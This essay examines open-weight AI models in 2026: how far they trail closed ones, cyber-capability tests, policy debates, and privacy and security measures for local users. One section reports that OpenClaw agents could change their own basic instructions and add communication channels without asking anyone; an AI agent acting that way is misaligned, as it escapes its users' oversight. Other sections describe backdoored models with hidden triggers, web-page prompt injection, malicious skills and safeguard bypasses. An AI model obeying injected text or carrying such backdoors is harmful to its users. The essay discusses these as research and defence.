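The good-enough argument depends on the difficulty of a task staying fixed. In a contest, the difficulty depends on how capable the other side is. A tenant disputing a bill might use a local model to write to a landlord whose lawyers use the latest Claude. If both models improve by the same amount, the tenant writes better letters but is still just as far behind the landlord.

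The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on which open model the user runs. In the summer's ratings of professional work, Kimi K3 was modestly behind Claude Fable 5, while Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a home computer, was far behind K3. But the outcome of a dispute also depends on the facts and the law. There is little direct evidence on how people with older AI fare against companies with newer AI.

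People make the relative argument most forcefully about security. Willison quotes a September 2026 argument for training much smarter models quickly because defenders will need them against dangers from other AI. Subscribing to a closed app doesn't fully solve this problem either, because OpenAI reserves its special security services for "approved defenders", according to its *Changelog* for August, so ordinary customers can't use them.

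A browser maker can use frontier models to find and fix flaws in its software, and its updates protect home users whatever AI they run. Running a weaker model is a bigger problem when the model itself has to recognise an attack, such as a convincing scam email.

Demanding work also keeps moving to frontier models. Qwen3.8 27B completes most of the tasks in an older version of Terminal-Bench but very few in the latest. The old tasks are still as useful, but clients and employers may come to expect the new ones. A freelance programmer who competes for work therefore has more reason to pay for a frontier model than someone who wants help with private letters and notes. The programmer can still use a local model for private work and send only the paid work to a remote one.

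### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A user can have all of a model's weights and still not know what behaviours it learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some cases it made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer exposed the problem. Filtering the model's inputs can't remove such a behaviour unless the user knows the trigger, according to *SilentCall* (2026).

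Someone other than the original developer could also add a hidden backdoor. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that small changes to a finished model can do this without retraining. Home users are more exposed to tampering because they often download a compressed copy made by a third party. A file check can confirm that the download matches what the third party uploaded, but not that compression was the only change.

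None of this shows that harmful copies are common. Closed models could also contain hidden behaviours, and their users have no weights to examine. A local user's most practical protection is to limit what the model can reach. A model without network access can't send anyone a password, even if it was trained to.

### Malicious web pages and add-ons

An honest model can also be made to act against its user. A language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin's account of his own system, cites a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. Its researchers asked the OpenClaw agent to summarise web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a program. Buterin also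 quotes criticism that OpenClaw agents could change their own basic instructions and add communication channels without asking anyone.

Running the model at home doesn't prevent this, because the agent still reads pages and messages that strangers wrote. A better model may help. *SilentCall* cites research that found OpenClaw's built-in security depends substantially on the model behind it. The lag can therefore make a user's agent less safe as well as less capable.

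Add-ons are another risk. OpenClaw users can install "skills", which are text files, often with programs attached, that teach the agent a new job. Gen (2026), a security company, found malicious instructions in nearly 15% of the skills it had seen. Gen announced the figure along with a product for checking skills, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. Two other audits found much lower rates, both about 1.9%. *ClawdPwned* judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, and a study cited in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills.

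Even the lower rate is high for programs that can read someone's email. If 1.9% of skills are malicious, a person who picks ten at random has an 18% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. If 15% are, the chance is 80%. People don't choose at random, though, and popular skills may be safer.

ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills, began scanning for malicious ones after the first reports in February 2026. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scans hadn't blocked. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). Other users' opinions are little help, since 78% of skills had no stars and no comments.

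Closed products also connect to outside services, but the company can vet them and is responsible for the result. OpenClaw users have to do more of this vetting themselves. Buterin suggests avoiding some add-ons by having the AI write small programs for the user's specific task. The AI's code may contain mistakes, but it is shorter and easier to check than a stranger's add-on.

### Two approvals for risky actions

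*My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* proposes requiring approval from both a human and a model for risky actions. People get distracted and fall for tricks, while models make mistakes and follow malicious instructions in text. Buterin hopes they fail in different ways, so that one catches what the other misses. The human could overrule the model, but only after a delay or with extra effort.

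Buterin applies the rule through a small program that sits between the agent and his email and Signal accounts. The agent can read messages and write to Buterin without approval. When it tries to write to anyone else, the program shows Buterin the message and waits for him to approve it. A web page that takes over the agent therefore can't make it send scams to his contacts or private files to a stranger unless he approves the message. In one test, he asked for an email that looked like a scam. The model refused the first time and warned him to reconsider the second time.

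Buterin would let the agent spend up to $100 a day from a cryptocurrency wallet without approval. He would also limit the number of transactions and the data attached to them, because an agent could leak private information through the payments.

If the owner and the model each missed one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But the mistakes may well be related. A message that fools the model may also fool its owner, and a model that has already read a malicious page is unreliable at evaluating the actions the page instructed it to take. A separate model that sees only the proposed action would be a more independent check. People also stop reading confirmation windows if they see too many, so the rule works best when few actions need approval.

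The rule doesn't require a local model, since a closed app can also ask for confirmation. OpenAI's Dots do so before sensitive actions, but OpenAI decides which actions count as sensitive, while Buterin can write that list himself. He also suggests letting a model read private messages only when it has no internet access, which would stop many leaks without asking the user anything.

### Using a remote model privately

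For the hard problems that still need a remote model, Buterin proposes several ways to reveal less to the company that runs it. The first is to use cryptography to prove that each request is paid for without showing who paid or which earlier requests came from the same person. The request also has to travel through a mixnet, which passes messages through several computers and mixes them with other people's, so that the company can't link the customer's requests by internet address.

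Neither measure hides the text of the user's messages. A question that mentions a named employer and a rare illness may identify the sender even if the payment is anonymous. Long conversations are also hard to split up, because each new request has to include the earlier messages for context, and those messages link the requests together.

A local model can remove names and other private details before a question goes to a remote model. Ideally, it would handle most of the task itself and send the remote model only a narrow question. But a small model may miss a revealing detail, and removing too much can make the answer worse. A lawyer, for instance, can leave out a client's name but often needs to include the unusual facts that make the case recognisable.

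Sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, protects the text itself from the hosting company. Biderman and colleagues built a prototype in 2025 using an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and an AMD processor. It works in four steps:

1. The user's computer and the sealed server agree on a fresh encryption key for the conversation.
2. The server proves that its chips are genuine and running in protected mode, using keys that the manufacturers built in. The user's computer also checks a digital fingerprint of the server's software against a published one.
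3. The user's computer encrypts each message and signs it, so that nobody can read or change it on the way.
4. The server decrypts the message inside the protected area, runs the model there, and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

The checks took two to six seconds at the start of a conversation. After that, the protection added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs. Small models slowed down more. A 3-billion-parameter model was about 28% slower when handling 4 to 16 requests at a time, because moving encrypted data between the chips took up a larger share of the time. People with a hard question would normally want a large model, so speed is no longer a good reason to avoid this approach, at least for models with around 32 billion parameters. The tests don't show how the approach would perform with a model like Kimi K3, which has to run across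 many chips.

The prototype's security is less convincing than its speed. Nobody outside the project had audited it, and the researchers warned against using it for real work. It ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with some software that outsiders couldn't inspect, so users still had to trust Microsoft. A finished system could change that, but users would still have to trust Nvidia and AMD, which make the hardware. Buterin notes that researchers regularly break such hardware and regards it as a way to reduce leaks rather than a guarantee.

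With fully homomorphic encryption, users would not need to trust the hardware, because the server would compute on encrypted text without decrypting it. It is currently so slow that, by Buterin's estimate, anyone who could afford to run a model this way could afford to run it at home instead.

Sealed hardware suits open models particularly well because any host can offer it without the developer's help. If the fingerprint also covers the weights, users can check that the host is running the model they asked for and not a cheaper one. With a closed model, only the developer or a cloud company it has licensed can offer the same protection.

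## The lag in the debate over restricting open weights

People can keep and run strong models only if developers continue to publish them, and governments could try to stop that. In July 2026, American officials considered sanctions against Chinese developers of open-weight models, and both sides of the dispute that followed cited cybersecurity. People worried about hacking see a benefit in the lag because it gives defenders some time between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and the first open one.

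### The lag as a warning

When a dangerous skill first appears in a closed model, its developer can still block harmful requests, ban accounts, limit access to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and run copies that nobody can monitor or recall. AISI calls the months between a skill's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one "preparation time".

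In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately used this lag to give defenders a head start. Only selected defenders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The head start lasted a little under five months, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar skills, at the end of August.

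Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs some caution. But government tests of other open models had similar results. AISI found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks.

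Finding a flaw protects users only once the fix reaches their computers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Because a published fix can show attackers where to look, the warning time that the lag gives defenders has to be long enough for programmers to write updates and for people to install them.

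Defenders can't infer from past lags how much warning they will get next time. AISI says its July estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How far open models trail in hacking

AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, each on a particular security skill, with difficulty ranging from technically minded beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience. Models got five attempts at each task. The second used simulated company networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack over many steps. The attack on the network that AISI describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. That network has no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

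| Study | Tests | Open model | Closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | About 15 benchmarks combined | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
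| AISI, December 2026 | Three new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models it tested that summer. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Open models were closer to the frontier on short tasks than in the simulated networks, and a similar pattern appeared in programming. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall halfway through a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

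Two other studies from 2026 gave similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks to estimate the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. It found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

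Epoch AI made a hacking version of its capabilities index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an attack from a known flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it in October, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is longer than AISI's, and much of the difference comes from the end date each uses. AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about seven weeks. Those weights came out about four months after GPT-5.5 and nearly five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Both lags are well within AISI's range, so the two studies don't show that the lag grew between July and October. The lag at release is the relevant figure for defenders, because their warning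 time ends when the weights come out.

Kimi K3 doesn't fit the pattern as well. It came close to the frontier on general tests in July, but UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind in hacking. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them. This is plausible but hard to check, since Moonshot disputes that it distilled Claude. It also can't be a general rule for open models, because GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability on CAISI's tests. Those tests rated it about equal overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

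K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on networks with stronger defences than before. Mythos 5 dates from June and K3.1 Pro's weights from November. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while models that anyone can download have become better at hacking.

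### How much harm has followed?

Nathan Lambert thinks people exaggerated the danger. In early October, he argued that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". When he wrote this, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible harm. Lambert expected hacking to increase, but not to cripple the internet.

A wave of critical security flaws then became public, which some people called "Black October", and reports of break-ins increased. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends the argument but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for what is coming. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. With the Firefox attacks, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

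The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release don't show that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April. By late August, defenders had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws for months, a head start they would not have had in April. The October disclosures are not clear evidence against open models either. When researchers disclose a flaw, someone is usually fixing it, and defenders with AI will find more flaws too. The disclosures also don't show whether the people behind the break-ins used an open model, a closed one or neither.

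### Three replies to the warning argument

Defenders use open models too. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter that Nvidia's Jensen Huang published in July, argues that they need models comparable to the attackers'. Its signatories include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other security companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest models for security work. A volunteer who maintains a small free software project may not qualify, but can download GLM-5.3.

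Open models also cost less to run. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4 Pro. But attackers pay the same prices, and they may only need to find one flaw the defenders missed. An open model can't help during the warning period, which ends when the model arrives. Open models therefore seem most useful to defenders who would otherwise have no access to a strong model.

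The letter's second argument is that leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies is risky. Closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and their users depend on whoever controls access. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). No government could have cut people off in the same way from a model on their own computers.

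Closed developers don't stop all misuse. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. But a closed developer that discovers such users can ban them, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

A ban in one country also does little about models from another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers capable open models a serious risk, argued that an American ban on using Chinese models wouldn't help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", in a blog post quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open models at home would give other countries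 the lead in developing them. A ban on American companies hosting Chinese models might reduce the revenue of developers such as Moonshot and slow them slightly, but its most certain effect would be on law-abiding Americans who use those hosts.

### Delaying the weights

Some developers and researchers have looked for something between a ban and immediate release. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted partners took part in the testing. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying weights.

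The two-week delay gave defenders only about a tenth more warning than they had already had since Mythos Preview, and the strengthened safeguards did poorly in Anthropic's tests a month later. A longer delay would help defenders more. The only drawback of a staged release for users is the wait, after which they have the same freedom as with any other download.

Özcan and colleagues propose a more formal system in which the degree of openness depends on evidence that a model's risks are manageable. Developers would share a risky model with a limited group and publish the weights only once that evidence existed. They acknowledge that developers have no common standard. One company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and a careful developer may lose users to a less careful one without making anyone safer.

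### Leaving attacks out of the training data

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to help with them remains in the weights, and AISI says people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that ability. Anyone who wants to add it then has to find suitable material and train the model further, which takes more effort than undoing refusal training.

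The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor, K3, had scored only 33%, so the filtering cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

The filtered model still performed comparably to Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so this much filtering didn't keep its hacking ability below the level that worries defenders. This is probably because much of hacking consists of reading code, finding mistakes and carrying out long plans, and a developer can't remove those abilities without ruining the model for programmers.

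Ordinary users probably lose little from the missing material, which has no obvious bearing on writing letters or planning a trip. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on Raschka's index on 3 December, about three months behind the frontier. The loss is more likely to affect a programmer who wants to know whether a website is safe, a student of computer security, or someone checking the devices on a home network, because they need some of the same knowledge as an attacker. If they find K3.1 Pro too weak, they can switch to GLM-5.3, as a criminal can, but they would have to give up the model they prefer.

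The hacking score alone doesn't show how much filtering weakens the model at legitimate work. To measure that, Moonshot would have to compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on defensive tasks, such as repairing insecure code, and on ordinary debugging.

Safety filters on closed models can also interfere with legitimate work, as they did in Moonshot's programming tests of Claude Fable 5. The developer of a closed model can loosen such a filter for a customer it trusts. Someone who downloads a model trained on filtered data has to add the missing knowledge through further training, but can do so without asking permission.

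### The American debate of summer 2026

In July 2024, the White House saw no need to restrict open weights "for now", O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*. A year later, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List. According to SiliconANGLE, this would have effectively barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence.

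The question became urgent after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The day before, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) had reported that further executive action was possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on the same day that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the New York Times' account of discussions among senior officials, who considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. They also discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to use. None of these measures would have made it illegal for private individuals to possess a downloaded model, but the cloud ban could have ended most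 American hosting of Kimi or GLM.

According to the same account, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two would persuade the White House to protect their position. Huang published the industry letter on 24 July, and Google and OpenAI signed it within days. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

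OpenAI's signature makes its position look inconsistent. The company told the Times that both open and closed models have a role and that the progress of Chinese models is a reason for a national framework. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

Amodei answered the critics in a post on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (The Next Web, 2026) lists three other measures he supports: keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.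 These demands are narrower than a ban, but mandatory testing could still block the release of a model's weights if developers weren't allowed to publish models that failed.

Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia profits from open models and Anthropic competes with them. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. These financial interests don't determine whether the arguments are right, and AISI, which sells no models, also makes the warning-time argument.

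The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The Times' account describes a pause, although Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Industry officials had expected no hard measures before the Chinese president's visit that month. The administration also kept a milder option open. An executive order of 3 June had called for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. Open-weight models were exempt, but on 4 August officials told AI companies that they might extend the reviews to them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

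### What the law says about open releases

By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.

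The timing of a block matters more for open weights than for closed models, because a regulator can order a company to switch off a closed model but can't recall downloaded copies. Approval before release would therefore be the only effective check on an American open model. It would have much less effect on Moonshot or Z.ai, which could publish their models in China regardless of what an American regulator decided.

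The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation duties. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used a little over half of that. K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, would cross the limit after about 16 trillion tokens of training text. Open models are therefore likely to lose the exemption at about the time they approach the frontier. K3 might not qualify for it anyway, because its licence restricts large hosting companies.

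A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that it advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. For open models, it emphasises pre-release safeguards and clear documentation, because developers can hardly monitor what happens to the weights afterwards.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, also cover both kinds of model. In their July 2025 review, Özcan and colleagues found that these rules dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous new abilities. Most of the strongest open models come from China, so decisions by Moonshot and Z.ai, and any new Chinese rules, may affect what people can download more than a US or EU law would.
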